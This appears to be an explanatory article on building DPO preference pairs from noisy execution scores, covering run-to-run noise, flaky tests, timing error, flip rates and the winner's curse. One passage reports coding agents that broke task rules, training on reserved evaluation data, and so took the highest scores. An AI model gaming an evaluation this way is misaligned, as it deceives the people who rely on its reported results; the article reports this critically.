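# Building preference pairs from noisy execution outcomes

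## What is a preference pair, and how does running something produce one?

A developer first trains a language model to predict enormous amounts of text, then trains it further on judgements about its outputs so that it gives more of the answers people want. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, a widely used method for the second stage that trains the model on preference pairs. A preference pair is a prompt with two outputs, one labelled "chosen" and the other "rejected".

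In the original setting, people produced the labels by reading two answers and picking one. Some tasks can be scored without human opinions. A developer can time a program, run a software patch against a test suite, or run an agent workflow (a script that calls language models and tools in some order) on a problem and score the result. This makes it easy to collect thousands of labels. But running the same program or workflow again can give a different score, so the label on a pair may reflect only chance.

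### From a prompt to a pair

Pipelines of this sort differ in detail, but most go through the same steps.

1. The developer picks a prompt, for example a programming problem with tests attached.
2. The model in training answers the prompt *k* times, where *k* is a small number such as 4 or 8. Each answer is a *candidate*.
3. The developer executes every candidate, once or several times. One execution is a *run*.
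4. Each run yields a score. If a candidate has had several runs, the developer usually averages them.
5. A selection rule compares the scores and marks one candidate as chosen and another as rejected.
6. DPO trains the model on the resulting pairs.

The simplest selection rule takes the highest-scoring response as chosen and the lowest-scoring as rejected. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), from a Japanese language-model project, describes a current example. The team sampled four responses to each prompt, had another language model score them, and broke ties randomly using a fixed seed. The same rule works on scores from execution.

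A less selective rule uses every comparison that has a winner. In *ScoreFlow*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write agent workflows, forming a pair whenever one workflow outscored another on the same problem by any margin. With eight workflows per problem, that allows up to 28 pairs. They ran the whole loop three times, with the newly trained model writing the next batch of workflows, so noise could enter the labels in every round.

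### What DPO does with the pair

The mathematics starts from an older model of contests. Suppose every output *y* to a prompt *x* has a hidden number *r*(*x*, *y*), its reward. The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, gives the probability that output *y*₁ beats output *y*₂ as

$$
P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}} .
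$$

If two outputs have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of winning. A reward higher by 1 gives an output about a 73% chance, and a reward higher by 3 gives it about 95%.

Before DPO, developers estimated *r* with a separate reward model and then used reinforcement learning to raise the expected reward, while charging the language model for drifting away from its starting point. The charge was a constant β times the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. This problem has an exact solution:

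$$
\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta} .
$$

Here π(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the ideal trained model gives output *y*, π_ref is the same probability under the starting model, and *Z*(*x*) is whatever number makes the probabilities for that prompt add up to one. Solving for the reward gives

$$
r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x) .
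$$

Bradley–Terry needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the awkward *Z* term cancels. The language model's own probabilities can then stand in for the reward, and the separate reward model becomes unnecessary. What remains is the DPO loss, the quantity that training tries to make small:

$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \sigma(m)\big], \qquad m = \beta\,\big[h_\theta(x,y_w) - h_\theta(x,y_l)\big], \qquad h_\theta(x,y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) .
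$$

The symbols are these:

- 𝒟 is the set of preference pairs, and 𝔼 is the average over it.
- *x* is the prompt, *y_w* the chosen candidate (the winner) and *y_l* the rejected one (the loser).
- π_θ is the model in training, whose adjustable parameters are θ.
- π_ref is the *reference model*, a frozen copy of the model from before DPO began.
- *h*_θ(*x*, *y*) is the log-ratio of a candidate: the logarithm of its probability under the model in training divided by its probability under the reference model.
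- β is a positive constant that the developer sets.

The remaining symbol, *m*, is the pair's margin. It is positive when training has increased the probability of the chosen candidate relative to that of the rejected one.

A larger β keeps the model closer to the reference model, as Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) explain in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*. For the model to give a label 90% probability, the margin has to reach about 2.2. The two log-ratios must then differ by 22 if β is 0.1, but by only 4.4 if β is 0.5, so with the larger β the model can reach that probability while moving much less from the reference.

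Training proceeds by small steps against the gradient of the loss, which for one pair is

$$
-\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big] .
$$

Each step raises the log-probability of the chosen candidate and lowers that of the rejected one, and the factor βσ(−*m*) scales both changes. At the start, the model and the reference model are identical, so the margin *m* is zero and σ(−*m*) is one half for every pair. By the time a pair's margin reaches 3, σ(−*m*) has fallen to about 0.05. Sasaki and Sato (2026), in *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization*, tracked these weights for 1,000 pairs while training two small GPT-2 models. Early on, the top tenth of the pairs held about 11% of the accumulated weight, close to the 10% that an even split would give. After 1,000 passes through the data, they held 40–44%. Long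 training therefore concentrates on the pairs that are hard for the model to order, which matters when some of the labels are wrong.

DPO pushes the chosen candidate's probability up, but that probability can still fall. The same parameters produce every output, so lowering the probability of one candidate can also lower that of a similar one. DPO often lowers the probability of both. The loss allows this because it depends only on the ratio of each candidate's probability to its probability under the reference model (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*). If the chosen candidate falls to half its original probability and the rejected one to a tenth, the margin still grows.

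The scores do not appear in the DPO loss. A pair that scored 0.9 against 0.1 and a pair that scored 0.51 against 0.50 enter it in the same way, each as a winner and a loser. When the scores are noisy, the loss therefore doesn't account for any doubt about the order.

### Three kinds of outcome

How much doubt there was depends partly on what the run measures.

The outcome of a run may be just a pass or a fail. In *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization*, Nechnech, Kim and colleagues (2026) sampled eight candidate programs for each problem, ran them against the tests that came with the dataset, and kept at most one that passed and one that failed. A passing program and a failing one make a preference pair. If all eight pass or all eight fail, the problem yields no pair. A single pass-or-fail run is a coarse measurement because a candidate that nearly always passes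 and one that passes half the time can easily get the same result.

Other runs produce a graded score. Wang and colleagues had a second language model, the executor, carry out each workflow, and scored the result between 0 and 1. For question answering, the score was F1, which measures overlap with a reference answer. For mathematics and code, it was the share of attempts that solved the problem, averaged over three evaluations. Graded scores distinguish candidates that a pass mark would group together. They also produce many narrow wins, each of which becomes a label under the any-lead rule. Wang and colleagues attribute the slow convergence they saw with ordinary DPO to variance and error in the scores.

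The third outcome is a measured runtime, for developers who want code that is fast as well as correct. In *SkelDPO*, Yu and Lyu (2026) ran each program 50 times and accepted the measurement if the standard deviation of the timings divided by their mean was below 0.01. They discarded programs that stayed unstable after retries. They then repeated the measurement in five separate processes and averaged the results. For each problem, the five fastest correct programs became the efficient group and the five slowest the inefficient group. Timings in nanoseconds almost never tie, so even two copies of the same program would be ranked as faster and slower. If a problem has exactly ten correct programs, the fifth and sixth fastest land in opposite groups however close their runtimes are. Stable timings make this less of a concern, but the difference in speed can still be tiny.

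### Two kinds of randomness

Chance enters this pipeline at two different points, and only one of them is a problem.

When the model answers a prompt eight times, it draws each answer at random. Training needs this variation, because eight identical answers would leave nothing to compare. The differences between answers can be large and real. Yu and Lyu generated 300 correct programs for a single problem. Most ran at between 1 and 1.5 times the speed of the slowest, but a few were up to three times as fast. In another task, removing duplicates from a list took 3 milliseconds with a built-in set and 27 with nested loops. The developer hopes to teach the model to prefer the faster program in a pair like this.

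The other randomness appears when the developer holds one candidate fixed and runs it again. The *expected score* of a candidate is the average it would get over endlessly many runs, and *execution noise* is the variation of single runs around that average. If μ is the expected score and ε the noise in a particular run, the observed gap between candidates A and B is

$$
s_A - s_B = (\mu_A - \mu_B) + (\varepsilon_A - \varepsilon_B) .
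$$

The label should reflect the first bracket, but it depends on the sum of the two. If A is truly better but the second bracket is negative and larger in size than A's lead, the pair enters the training set with A labeled as the worse of the two.

For some tasks, repeating the check always gives the same verdict. This happens, for example, when the candidate is a final answer to an arithmetic problem and the verifier is a program that compares it with the known solution. The verdict can still be wrong. Nechnech and colleagues tested the individual functions inside their programs, and for each of their three models they found more than a thousand cases in which a program passed the dataset's tests while one of its functions failed its own tests. Repeating a check helps only with errors that vary from run to run, so it won't expose a faulty program that passes every time because of a gap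 in the test suite.

Whether a task has execution noise also depends on what counts as the candidate. *AgentRewind* (2026), which compares ways for an agent to recover from mistakes in long tasks, reports an audit in which none of its 82 scoring programs drew a random number or used the network while judging. Yet when the same agent attempted each task three times, the three verdicts agreed on only 40 of the 82 tasks in the least consistent condition and 74 in the most consistent. The agent took a different route each time, and its tools and the timing of events could differ too. A deterministic scorer therefore gives a stable score if the candidate is the finished work from one attempt, but a noisy one if the candidate is a workflow that redoes the task on every run. Stable scores also don't show that an agent behaves consistently. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes five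 tasks on which an agent's repeat scores were tightly bunched because a fixed test suite mapped different routes onto the same result.

Workflows are the confusing case because one language model writes them and another executes them. Random sampling in the first model supplies the variety that training needs, while any randomness in the second is execution noise. Setting the executor's sampling temperature, which controls how random its word choices are, to zero does not remove this noise. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) found that agents' benchmark scores still varied between runs at that setting.

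### Candidates A and B

The example used from here on has two candidates that answer the same prompt, and each run of either one ends in a pass or a fail. Candidate A passes 70% of its runs and candidate B passes 50%. Their expected scores are 0.7 and 0.5, so a correct pair has A as chosen and B as rejected. The example assumes that runs are independent, meaning one result doesn't affect the next. The developer does not know the two percentages and sees only passes and fails.

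The gap of 0.2 between A and B is small compared with the noise in a single run. A pass-or-fail score with pass rate *p* has a standard deviation of √(*p*(1 − *p*)), which is about 0.46 for A and 0.50 for B, each more than twice the gap. A will sometimes fail when B passes, and a developer who runs each only once will then label the pair the wrong way round.

With more runs, the developer can use a significance test to judge whether an observed gap is bigger than luck would readily produce. The test gives a *p-value*, the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if A and B really had equal expected scores and the test's other assumptions held. It is not the probability that their expected scores are equal. Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026) reviewed 55 studies in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* and found misreadings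 of this kind even among people who teach statistics.

*Power* is the probability, calculated before any runs, that the test will detect a real difference of a given size, such as the 20 points between A and B. It grows with the number of runs and the size of the difference. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) stress in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* that power describes how the test behaves over many uses and cannot give the chance that one particular verdict is wrong.

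## Why do repeated runs give different scores, and how far apart are they?

How much a score varies between runs depends mostly on what the developer runs again. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) gave coding agents a working program that predicts which flights will leave late and asked for a better one. They scored each program by AUC, the chance that it ranks a late flight above an on-time one, on a million flights the agents could not access. When they re-ran a finished program, retraining its model from scratch, the score changed by no more than about 0.0002. Re-running the agent that writes the program typically gave scores with a standard deviation of 0.0107, roughly fifty times as large.

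The second figure comes from six pairings of an agent with a language model, each run 52 times with the same prompt, data, compute budget and machine type. The six average scores spanned only 0.0095, less than one standard deviation of a typical pairing's own runs. In comparisons of two pairings with the same model, the weaker one had the higher three-run average in 28 to 44% of the possible draws. The noise did not hide larger differences, since every run that kept to the rules beat the starting program.

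Ten of the 312 runs broke the rules. Five trained on evaluation data that the task had reserved, and five computed features from the batch they were supposed to score. These ten included the seven highest scores in the study, so a developer who marks the top-scoring run as "chosen" would teach the model to cheat. Excluding them also lowered the typical standard deviation from 0.0133 to 0.0107.

This is only one task. The agents also used hosted models, so the spread includes any changes the providers made. Still, the contrast between the two kinds of re-run is so large that it probably holds well beyond flight delays.

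### Language models inside the candidate

A language model often gives different answers to the same prompt, even at temperature zero, where it always picks the most probable next token (a word or piece of a word). Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains why. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits of the sum. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the low-level routines that do the arithmetic add in a different order when the batch size changes. The batch size depends on how busy the server is, so each user's results depend slightly on other users' traffic.

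Such tiny differences matter when two tokens are almost equally probable. Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large open model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

In a workflow, each answer becomes part of the next prompt, so a small early difference can send the rest of the run down another path, though it hardly matters in an encyclopaedia-style answer. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* examined 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks in which an agent must fix a reported fault in real software and unit tests check the fix. Runs of the same agent often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens and ended up with different strategies.

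Setting the temperature to zero could even make scores vary more between runs, or lower them. For one agent, the standard deviation of the benchmark score rose from 0.7 to 1.2 percentage points when the temperature went from 0.6 to zero. Another agent solved 20.4% of the tasks at temperature zero, compared with 31.4% at its recommended setting.

A standard deviation of one or two points looks harmless, but it describes an average over 500 tasks. If task *i* has pass rate *p*ᵢ and the tasks succeed or fail independently, the standard deviation of a benchmark score over *N* tasks is

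$$
\text{SD} = \frac{1}{N}\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i(1-p_i)} .
$$

Averaging over *N* tasks makes the noise in a benchmark score smaller than the noise on a typical single task by a factor of √*N*, which is about 22 for 500 tasks. A standard deviation of 1.5 points on the benchmark therefore corresponds to about 34 points on one task. The single-task figure is the relevant one for preference pairs, because each pair compares two candidates on one prompt.

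Counts of individual tasks support the same conclusion. One agent in the study solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt. Given five attempts, it would solve 52.9% at least once but only 15.5% every time, so about 37% of tasks would be solved on some attempts and failed on others. *SWE-agent* (2024) reported a similar pattern for an early coding agent. Six runs had an average success rate of 17.94% with a standard deviation of 0.49 points, yet together they solved 32.67% of the tasks.

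Graded scores can vary just as widely. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of office work in web applications, describes a task on which one model's scores ranged from 0.000 to 0.679 over three runs. The benchmark resets the applications to an identical state before each run, so leftovers from earlier runs can't be the cause. The paper attributes the gap to early choices, such as which application to open first or how to read an ambiguous form field. On an expense-reimbursement task, by contrast, the model Doubao scored 0.10 all three times. Because the noise varies so much between models and tasks, a developer can't measure it once and apply the figure everywhere.

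### Tools, containers and networks

Developers usually run agents in containers, isolated software environments with their own limits on memory and processing power. For *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, Anthropic's engineers ran Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, under six different limits. When the limit was exactly the amount each task specified, a brief spike in memory use could get a container killed, and 5.8% of tasks ended in an infrastructure error, compared with 0.5% when there was no limit.

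Not all of those errors produced a wrong verdict. Tripling the memory allowance cut them from 5.8% to 2.1%, but the success rate changed no more than chance would explain, because most of the killed runs would have failed anyway. Above triple the allowance, success rose faster than errors fell. The extra memory let agents install large packages or run test suites that need a lot of it, so it made the tasks easier as well as the measurements steadier. The score rose by 6 points from the strictest setting to no limit.

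Network delays have a similar effect. If a tool or model replies slowly and the task has a time limit, a sound candidate can run out of time. Anthropic's staff noticed that pass rates varied with the time of day, probably because heavy traffic slows replies, though they did not measure the effect. Runs affected by the same delays are not independent, so ten runs in the same bad hour can have similar scores that are all too low. If candidate A runs at night and candidate B at midday, repeating each at its original hour repeats the bias.

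Scores can also shift over months as tasks, or the things they rely on, change. Terminal-Bench (2026) revised 28 of its tasks for version 2.1, and pass rates rose most on those whose failures came from drift (something the task relied on had changed), mismatched resources or faulty specifications. A new score may therefore not be comparable with one stored months earlier, because the task may have changed in between.

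### Tests that fail at random

A test is flaky if it sometimes passes and sometimes fails on the same code. Its result may depend on the clock, on which of two parallel processes finishes first, or on files another test left behind. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) cites research in which flaky failures made up 2–16% of all test failures in large software projects. That is a share of failures, so it does not give the chance that a particular patch gets a wrong verdict.

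Even very reliable tests can give an unreliable verdict when a patch must pass all of them. If there are 200 tests, and each independently fails a correct patch once in 1,000 runs, the chance of at least one wrong failure is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18%.

The resulting errors mostly affect correct patches. A patch that breaks something will usually fail a reliable test, even if it passes the flaky ones. So when flaky tests mislabel a pair, a correct patch probably failed by chance and was marked "rejected".

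### Timing noise

A program's runtime varies with the contents of the processor's cache, what else the machine is doing, and when the operating system schedules the program. The variation is worst on machines that do several jobs at once. In *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026) wanted to reward a model for writing fast programs, and first timed the programs on the computers that were also running the training. When they re-ran unchanged programs and ranked each against a fixed list of human solutions, the rank moved by 41.2 percentage points on average. When they used a separate cluster that isolated each execution, and a ranking rule picked partly for its stability, the rank moved by about 3 points between repeated measurements.

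Noise distorts the timings of short tests more, because part of it is a delay of roughly fixed length. The tests for the programming problems that Chambon and colleagues started from lasted 0.088 seconds on average. A program that is 20% faster saves about 18 milliseconds on such a test, while the delays can be from 10 to 100 milliseconds. On a five-second test, it would save one second. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Language Models for Efficient Code Generation*, had already warned that timings of light computations could be orders of magnitude less stable.

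This means the tests used to build speed-based pairs may not separate the programs at all. Chambon and colleagues screened for this with a requirement called *duration filterability*. They timed human solutions known to be correct and kept a problem only if the spread of runtimes, relative to the typical runtime, was at least 0.3 on a measure that resists outliers. At most 3.8% of problems qualified with the original tests, compared with 48.2% after the team added tests with much larger inputs.

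When a model was trained on problems that failed the requirement, the share of its programs that were both correct and fast enough for the top 30% of the human ranking was 43.5% lower, in relative terms, than when it was trained on problems that passed. The training used reinforcement learning rather than DPO, so this is only indirect evidence about preference pairs. Duration filterability also describes a whole problem, so a problem can pass easily and still contain two programs with almost the same speed. If those two form a pair, which one is preferred will be mostly luck.

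#### How often is the "faster" program faster?

Several benchmarks for code speed include, for every task, an ordinary solution and one described as faster. These are effectively preference pairs. Le, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Code Performance Benchmarks for LLMs*, checked 1,538 of them from four benchmarks. They ran both solutions 30 times on an otherwise idle desktop computer, one task at a time, and applied a significance test to the runtimes. The "faster" solution was significantly faster in 94 tasks, or 6.11%. That share ranged from 4.3% to 13.56% across the four benchmarks.

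Nearly all of the 94 differences are probably real, because 92 of them showed a large effect. In those pairs, a randomly picked run of the faster solution beat one of the slower solution far more often than the reverse. With 30 runs each, equal programs would produce a gap that large less than once in a thousand comparisons. Passing the *p* < 0.05 threshold would be weak evidence by itself, since about 77 of the 1,538 pairs would pass even if every pair were equal, which is close to 94.

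Le and colleagues classed the other 94% of pairs as non-significant, but that figure is not purely about speed, because it includes pairs where the "faster" solution timed out or failed tests that the ordinary one passed. They read 308 of the non-significant pairs to find out why no speedup had shown. In 15, the two programs were identical, and in another 84 the changes, such as renamed variables or reordered conditions, did not affect speed. The remaining 209 had a real improvement that the tests did not reveal. In one task, the better solution replaced three nested loops with two, but the longest list in the tests had six elements.

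The labels on those 209 pairs were right, but the measurement was too weak to confirm them. When Le and colleagues had language models write more demanding tests, 45–49% of the pairs showed a significant difference, depending on which model wrote the tests. Testing on one long list would have been more useful than any number of extra runs on a six-element list.

### Graders that are themselves models

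When a language model grades the output, the grading adds its own noise. The grader is subject to the same batch effects as any other model, and to sampling randomness if its temperature is above zero. An essay that clearly deserves a 9 will probably get a 9 each time, but a borderline essay can get a different score when it is graded again. Borderline outputs are common when both candidates come from the same model.

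A developer can measure the grader's noise separately by grading one saved output 20 times, which costs far less than running the workflow 20 times. Averaging those grades doesn't reduce the variation between workflow runs, so if the saved output came from a lucky run, the average will still overstate how well the workflow usually does. Averaging also doesn't remove a consistent grader bias, such as a preference for longer answers.

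### Removing noise before any statistics

Some of this noise is avoidable, and removing it at the source is often cheaper than averaging it away.

**Deterministic inference.** Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the arithmetic routines so that batch size no longer affects the order of addition. All 1,000 answers about Feynman were then identical. In a separate speed test, the change increased a job's running time from 26 seconds to 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports a smaller average slowdown of 34.35%. SGLang also lets users set a random seed for each request, which makes runs repeatable at higher temperatures too. Both methods require control of the server, so a developer who rents a model on someone else's server can't use them.

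Repeatable scores can also mislead. Suppose candidate A from the running example is a workflow that succeeds on 70% of its runs because the model inside it words things differently each time. With everything fixed, A will follow the same path on every run and either always score 1 or always score 0. That score is still a single draw, and the expected score is still 0.7. If users will run the workflow under ordinary conditions, the developer should vary the seed and average the results.

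A prebuilt container freezes the versions of all its software, which prevents most drift and failed installations, but the developer has to build, store and occasionally update it. For memory, Anthropic recommends a guaranteed amount and a separate, higher ceiling, which for Terminal-Bench 2.0 could be three times the specified amount. A higher ceiling means fewer containers fit on each machine. At three times the specified amount, 2.1% of tasks still ended in infrastructure errors. It makes sense to repeat those runs rather than record them as failures, unless the candidate caused its own crash, for example by using up all the memory, because that failure is informative.

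**Recorded replies and simulators.** A developer can save the replies from a website or tool and play them back on later runs. This works well for a program that always sends the same requests, but an agent that takes a new route will soon request something that nobody recorded. A simulator, a working local copy of the service, can answer new requests, but someone has to build it and keep it faithful to the original. A simulator also doesn't remove the agent's own randomness. The scores from 0.000 to 0.679 in *SaaS-Bench* came from runs in which the applications started in the same state every time.

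To steady the timings, a developer can reserve processor cores for the program under test (pinning) and keep other work off the machine, but this reduces throughput. Running two solutions 30 times for each of 1,538 tasks takes 92,280 executions, and Le and colleagues ran only one task at a time. Timings can drift even on isolated machines. Chambon and colleagues compared stored timings with fresh ones on their cluster and found a rank correlation of only 0.54, which rose to 0.96 after they corrected for the state of the service. Alternating runs of the two candidates in the same session avoids much of this problem.

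Larger test inputs help by making the true difference bigger, but they also make runs longer. In Chambon and colleagues' training, the added tests increased total time by about 25%. Another option is to count the instructions the processor executes instead of measuring time. Liu and colleagues found that these counts hardly vary between runs, and modern processors can supply them with little overhead. But running time is what matters to users, and a program with fewer instructions can be slower if it spends its time waiting for data from memory.

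**Discarding flaky tasks.** The usual check is to run a known correct solution several times and drop the task if the verdict ever changes. A few reruns catch only the worst cases. A task that wrongly fails a correct solution 5% of the time will pass three reruns 86% of the time and 20 reruns 36% of the time. Strict filters also discard many tasks. Filtering on duration cut the collection of Chambon and colleagues from 2,723 problems to 1,302. Tasks that involve networks, parallel processes or many steps are the most likely to be unstable, so a model trained on the remaining tasks will get less practice at them.

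## How often does a single run put the wrong candidate first?

Suppose candidates A and B from the running example are each run once. A passes and B fails with probability 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35, which gives a correct label. A fails and B passes with probability 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, which gives a *reversed pair*, meaning that the rejected candidate has the higher expected score. In the other 50% of cases, the results match and neither candidate is preferred.

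A developer who discards ties keeps 50 of every 100 pairs, and 15 of those 50 have the wrong label. The *flip rate*, the probability that a pair's label reverses the true order, is therefore 30%. Breaking ties at random, as the LLM-jp-4 team did, keeps all 100 pairs but raises the flip rate to 40%, because half of the 50 ties also get the wrong label.

If A has the higher of two pass rates *p*_A and *p*_B, and the developer discards ties, then

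$$
\text{flip rate} = \frac{p_B(1-p_A)}{p_B(1-p_A) + p_A(1-p_B)} .
$$

The odds of a correct label are A's odds of passing divided by B's, which here is 7 to 3. The flip rate therefore depends on more than the gap between the pass rates. Candidates that pass 95% and 75% of their runs are also 20 points apart, but their flip rate is only 14%. For pass rates of 70% and 65%, the flip rate is 44%, close to the 50% expected from random labels.

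### More runs for each candidate

With *n* runs each, the developer compares the number of passes. The label is wrong whenever B's count *b* exceeds A's count *a*, so the probability of a reversed pair is

$$
\sum_{a<b} \binom{n}{a} p_A^{a}(1-p_A)^{n-a} \binom{n}{b} p_B^{b}(1-p_B)^{n-b} .
$$

For pass rates of 70% and 50%, this gives:

| Runs per candidate | Correct label | Reversed pair | Tie | Flip rate without ties |
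|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 15% | 50% | 30% |
| 3 | 54% | 17% | 28% | 24% |
| 5 | 64% | 16% | 20% | 20% |
| 10 | 76% | 12% | 12% | 14% |
| 20 | 88% | 7% | 5% | 7% |

Going from one run to three slightly increases the number of reversed pairs, because many former ties now produce a label and some of those labels are wrong. The flip rate still falls, since the number of correct pairs grows much faster. Halving it from its single-run value of 30% takes about ten runs of each candidate.

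Graded scores rarely tie, and a normal distribution is often a reasonable first approximation to their noise. If single runs of both candidates have standard deviation σ, the difference between two *n*-run averages has standard deviation σ√(2/*n*). When A's true lead is Δ, the probability that B nevertheless has the higher average is

$$
P(\text{wrong order}) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{\Delta}{\sigma\sqrt{2/n}}\right),
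$$

where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *z*. For a lead of half a standard deviation, Δ = 0.5σ, the error probability is about 36% with one run each, 24% with four and 8% with sixteen. Getting it down to 5% takes 22 runs each. A lead half as large needs four times as many runs for the same error probability.

Leads this small occur in practice. In Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka's flight-delay experiment, three-run averages had error rates of 28 to 44%. If the noise is normal, those rates correspond to true leads of about 0.5 to 0.1 standard deviations.

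Both calculations assume independent runs. If a candidate's runs have a pairwise correlation of 0.2, perhaps because they all took place in the same busy hour, ten of them provide only as much information as about 3.6 independent runs.

A training set contains pairs with many different leads, so it is useful to have an average. Suppose the expected scores of the candidates for a prompt follow a normal distribution with standard deviation *s*. The share of the variance in measured scores that comes from real differences is then

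$$
h^2 = \frac{s^2}{s^2 + \sigma^2/n} .
$$

For two candidates picked at random, the true difference and the measured difference have correlation *h*. Two normal variables with mean zero and correlation *h* have opposite signs with probability arccos(*h*)/π, so this is the average flip rate. With one run per candidate, the flip rate is 25% if the real differences are as large as the noise (*s* = σ) and 42% if they are a quarter as large.

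### The winner's curse

For DPO, developers still commonly pair the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one, and they seldom pair candidates at random. Some choose from more than the four responses the LLM-jp-4 team used. *BEACON* (2025), which studies when to stop sampling responses, describes choosing from 16.

The same rule can be applied to eight candidates with exactly the same expected score, each run once. One will come first and another last purely by luck. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reproduces a table in which the expected maximum of eight such scores is 1.43σ above their common mean. By symmetry, the expected minimum is equally far below, so the average gap between the top and bottom scorers is about 2.85σ. Two candidates chosen before the runs would differ by only 1.13σ on average. The developer gets a pair with a large score gap even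 though neither candidate is better. Such a pair, like a reversed one, is *spurious* because its label comes from luck.

Statisticians call the underlying effect the *winner's curse*. The observed performance of the top-ranked option is biased upwards (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024, *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse*). *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes the same effect when people choose between investments or projects using uncertain estimates.

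Ben-Haim's notes include a short proof. Let *v*ᵢ be the expected score of candidate *i* and *v̂*ᵢ its measured score. Call the candidate with the highest measured score *i*\*, and the one with the highest expected score *j*. Then

$$
\hat v_{i^*} - v_{i^*} \;\ge\; \hat v_{i^*} - v_j \;\ge\; \hat v_j - v_j .
$$

The first inequality holds because no candidate has a higher expected score than *j*, and the second because no candidate has a higher measured score than *i*\*. The quantity on the right averages zero because *j* does not depend on how the runs turned out. On average, the winner's measured score is therefore at least as high as its expected score, and usually higher. The same argument with the inequalities reversed shows that the lowest measured score tends to be too low, so selecting the highest and lowest scorers overstates the gap between them.

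Real differences between the candidates reduce this bias, but slowly. Smith and Winkler (2007), in a correction to *The Optimizer's Curse*, simulated three options whose true values were evenly spaced. With a spacing of 0.4 standard deviations of the noise, the top scorer was the best option only half the time, and its score was too high by 0.78 standard deviations on average, not the 0.51 given in the original paper. Averaging four runs halves the noise, so the same spacing becomes 0.8 standard deviations, and the top scorer is the best option 66% of the time. With sixteen runs, it is best 87% of the time.

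Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured how much of a winner's lead was real. They had language models rewrite their own instructions, four rewrites at a time, then picked the best rewrite on a small set of questions and tested it on others. When they selected on 16 questions, the winner's lead over its group's average shrank on the other questions to between 1% and 51% of the lead first measured, depending on the model and task. The noise came from which questions were in the small set rather than from repeated runs, but the arithmetic is the same. Under normal noise, the expected real share of a measured lead is *h*², and predictions of this kind were close to what Hu and Tang observed.

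### Does an inflated gap mean a wrong label?

Noise in a single run does not necessarily put the wrong candidate first. The winner's curse can exaggerate the gap between two scores without reversing their order, and DPO uses only the order. *Valuing Winners* (2026), which covers the same problem in randomised experiments, notes that uncorrected averages overstate how good the winner is but should still do well at picking it.

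If every candidate is equally noisy, the highest-versus-lowest rule makes fewer errors than random pairing. The figures below assume eight candidates with one run each, and normally distributed expected scores and noise.

| Spread of expected scores (*s*) | Real share of the measured gap | Flip rate, random pair | Flip rate, highest v. lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25σ | 6% | 42% | about 31% |
| 0.5σ | 20% | 35% | about 17% |
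| σ | 50% | 25% | about 4% |

*West-of-N* (Pace, Mallinson and colleagues, 2024) gives a theoretical argument for the rule. It uses a preference model, which predicts which of two responses people would prefer, to choose the best and worst of 64 responses as training data for a reward model. If the preference model's probabilities are never off by more than ε and the pool of responses is large enough, the best-and-worst pair has the correct label with probability at least 1 − 2ε. In the paper's experiments, adding these pairs improved the reward model's accuracy by up to about 2.3%, whereas doubling the training data typically adds about 1%.

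That guarantee needs a limit on the error for every possible pair. A single run does not provide one, since a candidate with a poor expected score can have one excellent run. In *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) make an even stronger assumption when they analyze best-versus-worst pairs, which is that an oracle always identifies the truly best response. Even then, they find that larger pools widen the gap within each pair but leave responses of middling quality in fewer comparisons, so the data contain less information about how to order those responses.

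Many pairs can also be useless even when the flip rate is low. Suppose seven of eight candidates are equally good and the eighth is better by 0.5σ. After one run each, the top and bottom scorers are both among the seven equal candidates in about 71% of pools.

Wang and colleagues used every comparison that had a winner. With this method, one very lucky run can put a mediocre candidate ahead of the other seven in a pool of eight, producing up to seven wrong labels. The pool's 28 pairs are therefore much weaker evidence than 28 pairs from separate runs.

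### Steady candidates and gambles

The case for choosing extremes assumes that candidates are equally noisy, but they often aren't. One workflow might check its work and make modest progress every time, while another tries something ambitious that either works completely or fails.

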